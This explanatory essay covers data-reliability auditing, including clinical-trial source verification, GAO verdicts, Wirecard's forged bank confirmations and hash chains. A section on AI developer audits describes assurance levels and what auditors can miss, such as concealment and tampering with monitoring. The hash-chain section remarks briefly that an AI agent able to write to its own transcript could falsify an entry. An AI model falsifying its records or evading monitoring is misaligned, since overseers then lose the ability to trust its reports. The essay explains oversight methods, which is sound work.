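Auditors can also choose records that look suspicious. For vaccination data, these might be records from months when a clinic reported more doses than it has children, or from clinics that hit their target exactly. In clinical trials, statisticians look for odd patterns in the data hospitals send and use them to decide which hospitals to visit. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021) reviewed such methods in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*.

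Good warning signs can greatly increase the auditor's chance of finding a false entry. In the database of 10,000 entries with one false entry, 300 random checks had a 3% chance of finding it. Suppose the auditor can pick out 500 odd-looking entries, and there is an 80% chance that the false one is among them. If she checks 300 of those 500, her chance of finding it is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

When an auditor selects entries by risk, the share of errors she finds will be higher than the share in the whole database. To estimate the overall rate, she has to give less weight to the entries she was more likely to pick, and weighting cannot correct for kinds of entry she never picks. A clinic that learns what auditors consider suspicious can also avoid it, for instance by reporting 97% of its target every month. It is sensible to keep part of the sample random, both to produce an unbiased estimate and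 so that no clinic can be sure of escaping a check.

### What checking changed in clinical trials

Nobody has the money to check every record in a vaccination audit, so those audits can't show what full checking would gain, but drug companies can afford to do it in their trials. When a hospital takes part in a drug trial, its staff write each patient's results in the medical file and then copy them into the trial's database. The company running the trial sends a monitor to compare the two, a check called source data verification. It became standard in company trials in the 1990s, after new guidance and some well-known cases of fraud, according to *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, and many trials aim to check 100% of the data.

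Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, tried to find out what this checking achieved. Working for TransCelerate, a non-profit whose members are drug companies, they used the records of 1,168 trials by 53 sponsors. The trials' software had logged when a monitor checked each data point and when anyone changed it. If a hospital changed a data point soon after the check and nobody else had queried it, the researchers credited the change to the monitor.

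In the median trial, checking led to changes in 1.1% of the data points. This rate varied by field, from 0.5% in studies of how the body absorbs a drug to 2.7% in cancer trials. Hospitals changed 3.7% of the data for any reason, including changes prompted by automatic warnings when someone typed an impossible value.

Sheetz and colleagues calculated the 1.1% from trials in which monitors had checked at least 30% of the data, though people sometimes cite it as the result of checking everything. They couldn't separate important data points from trivial ones, so a corrected date of birth counts the same as a corrected date of death. The figure also leaves out every error that the monitors missed, so it is not the error rate. Hospital staff may have copied data more carefully because they knew that a monitor was coming, in which case the figure understates the benefit of the visits.

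For adverse events, by contrast, Sheetz and colleagues found that in the median trial, hospitals added 7.5% of events to the database within a day after a monitor checked the visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Some of these events would have been added anyway, for instance because a laboratory result came back late, but monitors probably found many of them in the medical files.

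This difference makes sense. If a nurse forgets to enter a blood pressure reading, the form has a blank box that the software can flag. If she forgets to enter a headache, there is no blank box, because nobody expected the headache. Only tracing from source will find it. The low rate of corrections is a fairly good argument against having people compare numbers already in the database, but a poor one against looking for what is missing.

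The drug companies also supplied 1,376 major or critical problems that their own auditors had found. They attributed 11% to failures in source data verification and 39% to failures in source data review, in which a monitor reads the files to see whether the hospital ran the trial properly. Sheetz and colleagues concluded that monitors should spend more time reading and less time comparing. The researchers worked for drug companies that would save money by cutting checks, or for Medidata, which sells trial software and supplied the data. The numbers may well be right, but the researchers had a motive to call the benefit "negligible", and that word is too strong when the side effects are included.

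### Checking everything or checking by risk

The main argument for partial checking is cost. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research*, cite estimates that comparing trial data with medical files takes up 25 to 40% of a trial's budget. Most of the errors it finds are also harmless. Random typing errors in blood pressures, for example, affect the drug and placebo groups alike, so they make the results a bit noisier without favoring either group. Sheetz and colleagues describe a cancer trial in which researchers compared the fully checked data with the unchecked data. The corrections did not change the main conclusions, although they affected one secondary analysis. The full check had also missed four ineligible patients.

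Studies that compare the two approaches have mostly favoured partial checking. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned hospitals to heavy checking or to a level based on the trial's risks. They found the lighter approach "not inferior", meaning it wasn't worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. A 2021 Cochrane review of eight studies of monitoring strategies, summarised by Hamidi and colleagues, reached the same conclusion about serious problems, with moderate certainty.

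Hamidi and colleagues offer a less reassuring explanation for these results. If full checking misses a large share of errors, then checking less won't look much worse, even if neither approach is good. People who compare thousands of numbers by hand get tired and miss things, yet none of the 28 articles the team reviewed on the quality of source data verification had measured what share of errors the monitors catch. The team argues that companies shouldn't cut back on checks before they know how many serious errors would go undetected.

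Checking every record avoids sampling error, and it is the only approach that gives a good chance of finding a single false entry among 10,000, provided that the checker recognises it. The case for it is stronger when one bad record could do real harm, such as one for a patient who never agreed to take part, or when nothing earlier in the process would have caught the mistake. One of the studies in Hamidi and colleagues' review found that errors would have changed the results, and that study had few other controls on its data.

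Light checking can also leave long gaps between visits. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* covered 43 studies at a Swiss hospital, where monitors made 214 visits and recorded 2,961 problems. The monitors saw the value of the risk-based approach but worried that they visited too rarely to notice when a hospital kept making the same mistake.

Regulators favor choosing which data to check according to risk. The US Food and Drug Administration advised companies in 2013 to concentrate on critical data for a sample of patients and visits. In 2016 the international guidelines for clinical trials told sponsors to use a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach" (quoted in *Monitoring in practice*), and a 2025 revision keeps that principle. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which advises researchers on how to write trial protocols, discusses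 alternatives to reviewing all the data and describes the evidence for central statistical checks as stronger than that for some other methods. Companies were slow to follow. According to Hamidi and colleagues, only about 20% had adopted reduced source data verification before the COVID-19 pandemic.

For most audits, combining full checks with sampling makes more sense than relying on either alone. The auditor can check every record where a single error would be serious, take a random sample of the rest to estimate the error rate, and use any remaining time to check records that look suspicious. Where both the source records and the report are electronic, software can compare every entry for very little money, so there is little reason to sample. A person still has to read the files to find side effects that nobody entered and to judge whether each patient belonged in the trial.

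## Deciding whether the data are reliable enough

Once the auditor knows roughly how far the figure is from the records and how much of the gap nobody can explain, she has to decide whether people should use the figure. GAO allows three verdicts. Data are sufficiently reliable if the errors and gaps are acceptable for the purpose and the data aren't expected to mislead anyone. They are not sufficiently reliable if key fields contain too many errors for the purpose, or if using the data would probably lead readers to a wrong conclusion. They are of undetermined reliability if the auditor has doubts she can't resolve, or too little information to judge.

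The first two verdicts depend on whether the errors are material, meaning large enough to change the conclusion someone draws from the data. GAO asks whether a reasonable person who knew about the errors would doubt the finding. Parts of the same database can get different verdicts. For example, a register with half its birth dates missing may still have an accurate count of doses.

GAO has auditors weigh the results of their tests together with three other factors:

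- **Importance.** A number that is the only support for a recommendation needs more checking than one that backs up other evidence. Precision matters too. If an auditor only needs to know that charities could shelter 400,000 to 500,000 people after a disaster, she can tolerate errors that would ruin an exact count.
- **Corroborating evidence.** This is evidence from another source that bears on the same figure. It is strongest when it comes from several independent sources and takes different forms, such as documents, interviews and physical inspection. Two websites that both copied the ministry's total don't corroborate it.
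- **Risk.** Errors do more harm in figures that lawmakers will rely on or that people will quote widely.

GAO gives no formula for combining these factors, so two competent auditors can reach different verdicts. When they do, their managers decide.

### One 8% error and two decisions

Suppose a district has 10,000 infants, and its clinics report giving 9,200 of them a third dose of a vaccine, for 92% coverage. An auditor checks these doses against the clinics' registers and finds no record of 8% of them, so the records support only 8,464 doses, or about 85% coverage.

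The health office first wants to know whether the district's cold store, which can handle 15,000 doses a year, is big enough. It is big enough for either 8,464 or 9,200 doses. The answer would change only if the clinics had failed to report about 5,800 doses. The auditor should trace some doses from the registers to check for this, but an omission that large would be hard to miss. The data are reliable enough for this decision.

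The ministry also stops sending mobile clinics to a district once its coverage reaches 90%. This district reaches 90% in its reports but not in its records, so the same 8% error is material for this decision, and the data are not sufficiently reliable. The missing records don't prove that the children missed their doses, but the ministry would be withdrawing the clinics based on doses that nobody can document.

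The auditor could have worked out how much error the second decision can tolerate before she opened a register. Coverage falls below 90% if more than 200 of the 9,200 doses, or about 2.2%, are unsupported. If a sample gives her a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 13% for the unsupported share, the interval for supported coverage is 80 to 89%, and she can be fairly confident that coverage is below the cutoff. If the interval for the unsupported share is 1 to 15%, she can't tell whether coverage is above or below the cutoff.

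In a 2017 report on duty-free cigarettes sold near the Mexican border, GAO found the same data usable for one purpose but not another. Stores there had filed 18,504 export records over six years. GAO divided the value of each sale by the quantity and found that many of the resulting prices were implausibly low. At some ports, the median price doubled or halved from one year to the next. GAO decided that it couldn't use the records to describe how many cigarettes the stores had sold or what they were worth, but that it could use them to examine how the stores filled in their forms, since the implausible prices were useful evidence on that question.

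### When the auditor can't tell

"Undetermined" is a finding that the auditor looked for evidence and there wasn't enough to decide whether the data are reliable. If she called such data reliable because she found nothing wrong, organisations could pass an audit by withholding their records, while calling the data unreliable might make readers think she had found errors. Without other evidence, the BCG reports from Cuamba's facility A are of undetermined reliability for the eight months with no tally sheets.

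Under GAO's guidance, auditors can classify the reliability of data as undetermined when they have no access to the source, have no authority to demand more information, or find that someone has deleted the original files. They can also do so when the data come from too many organisations to examine each one. Poor planning is not an acceptable reason to rely on undetermined data as key evidence. Auditors should first try other routes, such as contacting people who have used the data and looking for research based on them.

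For a 2018 report, GAO wanted to know how many lead pipes connect American homes to water mains. The American Water Works Association, an industry group, had estimated 6.1 million from the answers that 978 water systems gave. These were not a random sample of the 68,000 systems that the lead rules covered. Many systems also had no inventory of their pipes, so some had guessed. GAO judged the estimate to be of undetermined reliability. It still published the number, but explained these problems and put the number under a heading that said the total was unknown.

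An auditor with weak data can do several things:

- **Add a caveat**, as GAO did with the lead pipes.
- **Report the number less precisely.** The US Coast Guard had no cost estimates for most of the projects on one of its lists of planned construction, so GAO reported that its backlogs would cost "at least $2.6 billion". This works when the gaps can only make the true figure higher. Rounding is less useful against a consistent bias. Changing 9,200 doses to "about 9,000" still overstates the 8,464 that the records support.
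- **Look for other data**, and assess those too. When a US trucking regulator changed how it counted its safety interventions, GAO gave up on analysing the counts and used the regulator's estimates to describe general trends. This is a fairly weak substitute, since the estimates came from the same agency.
- **Change the question.** Congress had asked GAO how working from home affected the handling of veterans' disability claims. The records of hours worked at home were too poor to answer that, so GAO reported on how the agency kept those records.
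- **Stop the audit.**

If the auditor wants to use data of undetermined reliability, GAO requires her to consult her managers and explain the decision in the report. Acceptable reasons include having good corroborating evidence or using the data only as a general indicator.

### Does judging by purpose excuse bad data?

An auditor who finds an 8% error could look for a purpose for which the data are still accurate enough, and GAO lists changing the planned use of the data as one remedy. Readers may also forget which purpose the data were approved for. If the auditor approves the district's figures for planning its cold store, officials may announce only that their vaccination data passed an audit.

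GAO's rules give some protection. The audit team decides which data to use, even if whoever requested the audit wants something else. The team must describe in its report any problems it found, and GAO encourages it to name the purpose. Auditors can also use data and criticise them in the same report. GAO used the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract database to report that the department had committed about $46 billion over three years, but it described the data as incomplete in the heading and recommended that the department fix the gaps. However, GAO usually doesn't recommend a fix when the data are inadequate only because the auditor wanted to use them for a purpose the organisation doesn't collect them for.

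A fixed pass mark for every purpose would be worse, because it can be much more lenient than judging by purpose when a decision is close. Under a rule that accepted any error below 10%, the district's figures would pass for both decisions, and the ministry would wrongly withdraw its mobile clinics. Dara Malo's reports similarly passed Ethiopia's 90 to 110% rule during a whooping cough outbreak.

The objection is valid for auditors who choose the purpose after seeing the errors. The best protection is to write down the intended use, and the error that would change the decision, before testing the data. An auditor who later changes the question should say that she couldn't answer the original one, as GAO did with its question about working from home.

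### Assurance and opinions in company reports

Auditors of company reports have to tell readers how thoroughly they checked as well as what they found. They describe the thoroughness as a level of assurance, an idea that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts to AI developers. Audits of annual accounts normally give reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. Sustainability reports, which cover things like carbon emissions, often get only limited assurance.

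To give limited assurance on a company's emissions, an auditor might ask how the company calculated them and compare the total with last year's and with the factory's output. For reasonable assurance, she would also test the company's controls and trace a sample of the numbers to fuel invoices and meter readings. With reasonable assurance she says that the report is fairly stated, but with limited assurance she says only that nothing she saw made her think it was wrong, which is a much weaker claim if she didn't look at many records.

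The type of opinion depends on what went wrong and how much of the report it affects:

| Problem | Confined to part of the report | Affects the report as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found material errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If an auditor can't count the stock in one of a company's 20 warehouses, she can give a qualified opinion, saying that the accounts are sound except for the stock she couldn't check. If a fire destroyed most of the company's ledgers, she would have to disclaim an opinion, meaning that she won't say whether the accounts are right. Similarly, an auditor checking emissions data might give a qualified conclusion if meter readings were missing from one small plant, but would give a disclaimer if data were missing for most of the company's plants.

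A disclaimer is the closest equivalent to GAO's "undetermined". The main difference is that a financial auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, for investors who will use them in many ways, whereas GAO judges data for a particular use.

### How many AI developers' claims can outsiders check?

AI developers publish many claims about how capable and safe their models are, usually without an auditor's opinion. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) tested whether readers could validate such claims using only the information developers released with them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric, designed to measure whether someone else could reproduce each claim, and found that only 21% were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and no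 access to the setting in which it ran.

For a reader who has only the published documents, the other 79% are of undetermined reliability, which doesn't mean they were false. Some could be checked in other ways, for instance by paying to use the model and running a similar test.

Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and the 21% is imprecise because it represents only about 13 of the 61 claims. Even if the 61 had been a simple random sample of developers' claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. Claims in the same document tend to share the same gaps, which widens the interval further, as it does with clinics in the same district. Chaudhury devised the rubric for this study, and a stricter or looser one could give a different result.

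In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims from 68 model cards (documents describing a model) and 24 reports from the HELM benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38% of the claims well supported and 20% unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26% were well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. These figures aren't directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because a claim can have some support without giving readers enough detail to reproduce it. But in both studies, most claims fell short of the top standard.

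*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about promises they made to the US government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that scored zero may have poor security, or it may have good security that it doesn't describe in public, and an outsider would need internal access to tell which.

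### What an AI auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits with such access. At each level the auditor takes less on trust:

| Level | Length | What the auditor takes on trust | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Most of what the company tells her | Hidden systems, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
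| AAL-2 | Months | The parts she sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The chips and cryptographic tools are sound | New methods of evasion, chips compromised before delivery |

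At AAL-1, the auditor runs her own tests on a particular system but relies on the company's written statements about how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion at this level, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The value of such a conclusion depends on how thoroughly she looked for evidence, as it does with limited assurance on a sustainability report.

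At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests, interviews staff and reads records of its decisions to release models. She can catch a company that published only its best results or skipped its own safety procedure. But she can't sample a training run that nobody told her about, much as WHO's survey teams can't visit a clinic that isn't on the master list. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to accept the company's account of how much computation it used.

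An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision and continuously monitors the company's computing, so she should notice a large undisclosed training run if the company's computing records are good enough. AAL-4 is designed for a company that may be trying to cheat, so it adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, and checks on the chips themselves. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

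They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. When they wrote, they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. In their summary, they write that auditors at AAL-4 "can rule out the possibility of materially significant deception". This is too strong, because they also list unknown methods of evasion among the things AAL-4 can miss.

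Brundage also has an interest in the proposal. He used to lead policy work at OpenAI and has since founded a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems. I expect these interests to affect their estimates of cost and feasibility more than their account of what each level misses, which is quite frank. They acknowledge, for example, that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

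Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage companies from hiding records, but it goes further than financial auditing does. A financial auditor who can't get the evidence normally says so in a disclaimer, or resigns, without concluding that the missing records would have looked bad.

An AI audit can also go out of date quickly. A clinic's register for March should change afterwards only to correct errors, but a developer can change a model's filters or give it new tools the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to specify which version and settings it covers, and to lapse when these change materially.

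### The audits Illinois will require

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first US state law to require independent audits of AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

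The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain each deviation, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, although the developer chooses the auditor. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

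Lawyers disagree about what the audit must cover. Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of the developer's compliance with the law's obligations, which include reporting serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as covering only the section on the developer's published safety framework, which explains how the developer manages catastrophic risks. On this narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

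On either reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the rules. The developer's framework must state the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developer could choose weak ones, keep to them and still get a good report. The word "substantially" also leaves the auditor to judge which deviations are material.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly lets the state see the full report.

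## Source records that are false or altered

All the checks so far compare a reported figure with source records and treat the records as the standard. The case for relying on a match has three premises:

1. A match shows that two documents agree.
2. Their agreement supports the figure only if whoever made the record made it independently of the report.
3. It also requires that nobody has since changed the record to fit the report.

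An auditor can establish the first by counting. She often has to assume the other two.

A match with the source records supports a reported figure only to the extent that a match would be less likely if the figure were false. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a clinic inflated its figure. If honest figures match the records 90% of the time and inflated ones 10% of the time, a match cuts the chance of inflation to 10%. But a clinic that inflates its figure may also rewrite its register. If inflated figures then match 90% of the time too, the chance stays at 50%. If they always match, it rises to 53%, because honest clinics sometimes make mistakes.

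### Three ways to pass a recount

If the district gave three weeks' notice of an audit, the nurse at the clinic that reported 120 malaria cases but had only 104 in its register could add 16 invented rows. The auditor would then count 120 cases and get a perfect verification factor, but only because the nurse had changed the register to match the report. Other evidence might expose her. The drug stock would still show only 107 courses used, and the new rows might all be in the same pen or dated on a day when the clinic was closed. Falsified registers could also explain the pattern in Dara Malo, where the registers agreed with the reports but not with the household survey, though nobody has shown that staff there falsified them.

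A record can also be accurate at first and falsified later. Suppose a factory's electronic log lists 14 injuries, and a manager deletes three of them before reporting 11 for the year. Tracing in either direction will find nothing wrong, because the three injuries are now missing from both the log and the report. As with honest corrections, the auditor needs a backup or a history of changes to see what the log contained before the deletion.

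The third case shows that the two conditions aren't quite sufficient. A charity says it housed 200 families, but 40 of the files contain no evidence that the family moved in. The auditor asks for 20 files, and the charity picks 20 good ones. All 20 are genuine, independent of the report and unaltered, but they don't show whether the other 180 families moved in. If the auditor had picked 20 at random, her chance of seeing no bad files would have been about 1%. She therefore has to choose the files herself, from a list she has some reason to think is complete.

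### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the country's main share index. It said much of its business came from three partner firms in Asia and the Middle East, which processed card payments for customers Wirecard sent them. Wirecard recorded the customers' fees as revenue. Most of the money it was owed supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee held for it, as security against losses.

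After the Financial Times questioned whether this business was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) found no discrepancy between the trust balances in Wirecard's books and the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY, Wirecard's regular auditor. But the balances had to match, because Wirecard's accountants had taken theirs from the trustee's confirmations. Instead of recording individual payments into the accounts, each quarter they entered whatever sum would bring the books up to the confirmed balance.

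KPMG never got the bank statements it wanted for around €1 billion of payments that had supposedly reached the trust accounts between 2016 and 2018. The trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and, KPMG was told, no longer answered requests. KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary of the company under investigation.

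A second trustee, an Asian law firm recommended by the first, had meanwhile taken over, and the money had supposedly moved to two other banks. KPMG collected several kinds of evidence about the new accounts and about the partners' business:

| Evidence | How KPMG got it | What it seemed to show |
|---|---|---|
| Statements for four bank accounts | Electronic copies | Large deposits in the trustee's name, with no mention of Wirecard |
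| A bank employee's statement | In person, on a visit to a branch | One bank held the money for Wirecard |
| Confirmations from both banks | Scans passed on by EY | The money belonged to Wirecard companies |
| Over 200 million transaction records for December 2019 | Data from Wirecard's own platform | The partners' accounts were right to within 0.017% |

The papers could even be reconciled with each other. For both accounts at one bank, the confirmed balance was €1,000 lower than the balance on the bank statement. KPMG was told that the trustee had deposited €1,000 of its own money to open each account, and that the bank had left this out of the confirmed balance because it didn't belong to Wirecard.

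Some of the evidence also turned up suspiciously late. Wirecard had told KPMG that nobody took formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but EY handed over minutes of those meetings four days before KPMG finished its report. KPMG didn't establish when they were written. It had also received a list of the management board's resolutions and later saw one that wasn't on it, so it couldn't tell what else was missing.

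At least some documents were apparently forged for the investigators. KPMG had asked to see the authorisation for a €50 million payment that Wirecard received in 2018, supposedly from one of the trust accounts. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), police found evidence that in early 2020 the company's former head of accounting forged papers linked to this payment, which then went to KPMG and EY. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

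KPMG concluded, rightly on the evidence it had, that it could not say whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. In GAO's terms, they were of undetermined reliability. But Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published a few days later, claimed that the revenues had been "verified" to the standard of an annual audit, and listed balance confirmations from the trustees and partners among the documents the company had supplied.

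KPMG had also asked for confirmations sent straight from the bank departments that handle such requests, but these hadn't arrived when it reported in April, which it blamed on the coronavirus. In June, both banks said the accounts didn't exist and the documents confirming them were fraudulent, according to Forensic Legibility's *Corporate Treasury Verification Failure Through Unconfirmed Trustee Account Balances at Wirecard*. That report is anonymous, but it fits what Wirecard announced. On June 18, the company disclosed in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that EY had found insufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the group's balance sheet, and that there were signs of "spurious balance confirmations". Four days later, it conceded in *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020)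 that the money probably did not exist.

The criminal trial of three former managers was still under way in December 2026, when Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reported that the court planned to give its verdict in January. One defendant, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the charges. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, says the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. The presiding judge said in September that the trial had produced no sign that this business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The trust balances were false even if Braun is right. If the judge is right, the 200 million transaction records were presumably fictitious too, and their near-perfect match with the partners' accounts would then show only that someone had kept the fabricated figures consistent.

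### Controlling the route of a confirmation

An external confirmation is a third party's statement about a figure, sent directly to the auditor. It can be very strong evidence because a bank, for example, normally has no reason to invent a customer's balance. But the company could forge a letter from the bank, so the auditor has to control how her request reaches the bank and how the reply comes back.

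The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors to choose what to confirm with third parties, send the requests and receive the replies themselves. This rule, in *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. If a reply goes to anyone else, the auditor must ask the third party to send it again, directly to her. If it never comes, she must treat the request as unanswered and look for other evidence. A reply given only orally also counts as no answer. Signs of tampering include an unexpected sender address, a missing signature, or no trace of the original request.

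The standard is a useful test of the evidence, although it covers US audits and didn't exist when KPMG investigated Wirecard. Under it, the bank employee's statement would count as no answer. The scans came to KPMG through EY, so KPMG would have had to ask the banks to reply again. EY's position is harder to judge, because the confirmations were addressed to it and the available accounts don't establish exactly how each one arrived. Forensic Legibility says they came through channels that Wirecard controlled or influenced.

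For cash held by third parties, the PCAOB requires auditors either to obtain a confirmation or to look directly at information held by a knowledgeable outside source, such as the account page on the bank's secure website. For customers' unpaid bills, auditors can instead rely on outside documents that the company received, such as shipping papers, if experience suggests that customers won't reply to confirmation requests. According to the standard, a blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance itself, may provide more reliable evidence. A bank clerk has to look up the balance to fill it in, but could approve a printed one without checking the account. However, fewer people may reply to a blank form.

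An auditor who controls how requests and replies are sent can still be misled if she asks the wrong person. A letter from Wirecard's trustee would have been worthless as evidence if the trustee was dishonest, even if nobody had tampered with it on the way. KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had assessed either trustee's reliability before appointing it. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the third party has a motive to mislead them, but leaves the choice of whom to ask largely to their judgement. For a bank balance, the auditor should ask the bank that holds the money, using contact details she found herself. She should address the request to the department that handles them, since a single branch employee is easier to bribe or impersonate.

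The previous US standard already required auditors to control the confirmation process, and the PCAOB had punished some for failing to do so, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2023). The new standard is clearer, but auditors who ignored the old requirement could ignore the new one as well.

### What makes a source record trustworthy

Often no third party can confirm the data, so the auditor has to judge the organisation's own records. Clinical trials are one example, because hospitals write most of the records on which a drug's approval depends. Under ICH E6(R3), the 2025 revision of the international guideline for clinical trials, source records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete.

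An attributable entry identifies who made it. The auditor can then ask that person about it, check whether she was at work that day, and find out whether she stood to gain from the number. A contemporaneous entry was written at the time of the event. A nurse who writes down a blood pressure as she takes it usually doesn't know which reading would help the trial, whereas someone filling in the file months later may know. The 16 rows added to the malaria register would fail this test if the auditor could find out when the nurse wrote them.

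The guideline accepts either the original record or a certified copy, which somebody has verified to contain the same information, including relevant metadata such as the time of entry. An uncertified scan doesn't qualify. A database printout shows the current values but may not show that someone changed them. KPMG had almost nothing except electronic copies and warned that it couldn't verify their authenticity.

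Staff may correct a source record, but they must make the change traceable, must not hide the original entry, and should explain the change where necessary. On paper, a nurse can draw a single line through the old value, then sign and date the new one. In an electronic system, an audit trail should record who changed what, when and, where applicable, why. If the factory had kept its injury log this way, the three deleted injuries would still be visible.

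Under ICH E6(R3), the company sponsoring a trial should not have exclusive control of the data that hospitals enter, because it could then change them without anyone noticing. Investigators should also define before the trial which documents will count as source records. Otherwise, a hospital with two conflicting documents could later choose the more flattering one.

An auditor can check most of these properties by examining the record and the system that holds it, but not accuracy or completeness. If a nurse invents a reading, signs it and enters it at the right time, the false entry will still be attributable, legible, contemporaneous and original.

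### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

An audit trail's reliability depends on the controls around it, since an administrator with enough access may be able to edit the trail too. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and the fingerprint before it, so changing one entry changes all the fingerprints that follow.

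In a toy version for a clinic's daily vaccine doses, each day's fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of 7 times the previous day's fingerprint and 13 times that day's number of doses. Monday has no previous fingerprint, so its sum uses 0 instead.

| Day | Doses entered | Fingerprint | Doses after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 56 | 12 | 56 |
| Tuesday | 15 | 87 | 25 | 17 |
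| Wednesday | 9 | 26 | 9 | 36 |

For Tuesday, for example, 7 × 56 + 13 × 15 = 587, which gives 87. On Wednesday evening the clinic sends the latest fingerprint, 26, to the district office.

A month later, a clerk changes Tuesday's 15 doses to 25. If he leaves the fingerprints alone, the auditor will calculate 17 for Tuesday and see that the log has 87. If he recalculates them all, the log will be consistent again, but its last fingerprint will be 36, while the district office has 26. Without the district office's copy, nobody would know he had changed the log.

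The clerk can beat the toy function by also changing Wednesday's doses from 9 to 39, which makes the chain end in 26 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody has found a practical way to construct a different log with the same fingerprint. These fingerprints also cover the whole text of each entry, including names and times. To correct an honest mistake, staff add a new entry that refers to the old one.

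If the fingerprints agree, the auditor can be confident that nobody has changed, removed or reordered any of the three entries since Wednesday evening. She can't rule out an earlier change, because the clerk could have altered Monday's entry on Tuesday and recalculated the chain before anyone outside the clinic had a copy. Sending a fingerprint after every entry would leave little time for such a change.

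The chain also can't show that an entry was true. If the nurse gave 10 doses on Tuesday and wrote 15, the fingerprints can only reveal later changes to the 15. If Wirecard had put its forged bank confirmations into a hash chain on the day they arrived, the chain would have shown only that nobody had altered the forgeries since. AI records have the same weakness. A developer could commit in advance to inaccurate records of its computing work, and an AI agent that can write to its own transcript could falsify an entry before the system fingerprints it.

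An intact chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. If the nurse vaccinated six children at a school on Tuesday and never entered them, the three fingerprints would be the same. A dishonest clinic could also keep two logs and send the district fingerprints from only one. To find the six children, the auditor needs evidence that the clinic doesn't control, such as the school's list of who was vaccinated that day.

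## Checks used when source records are missing

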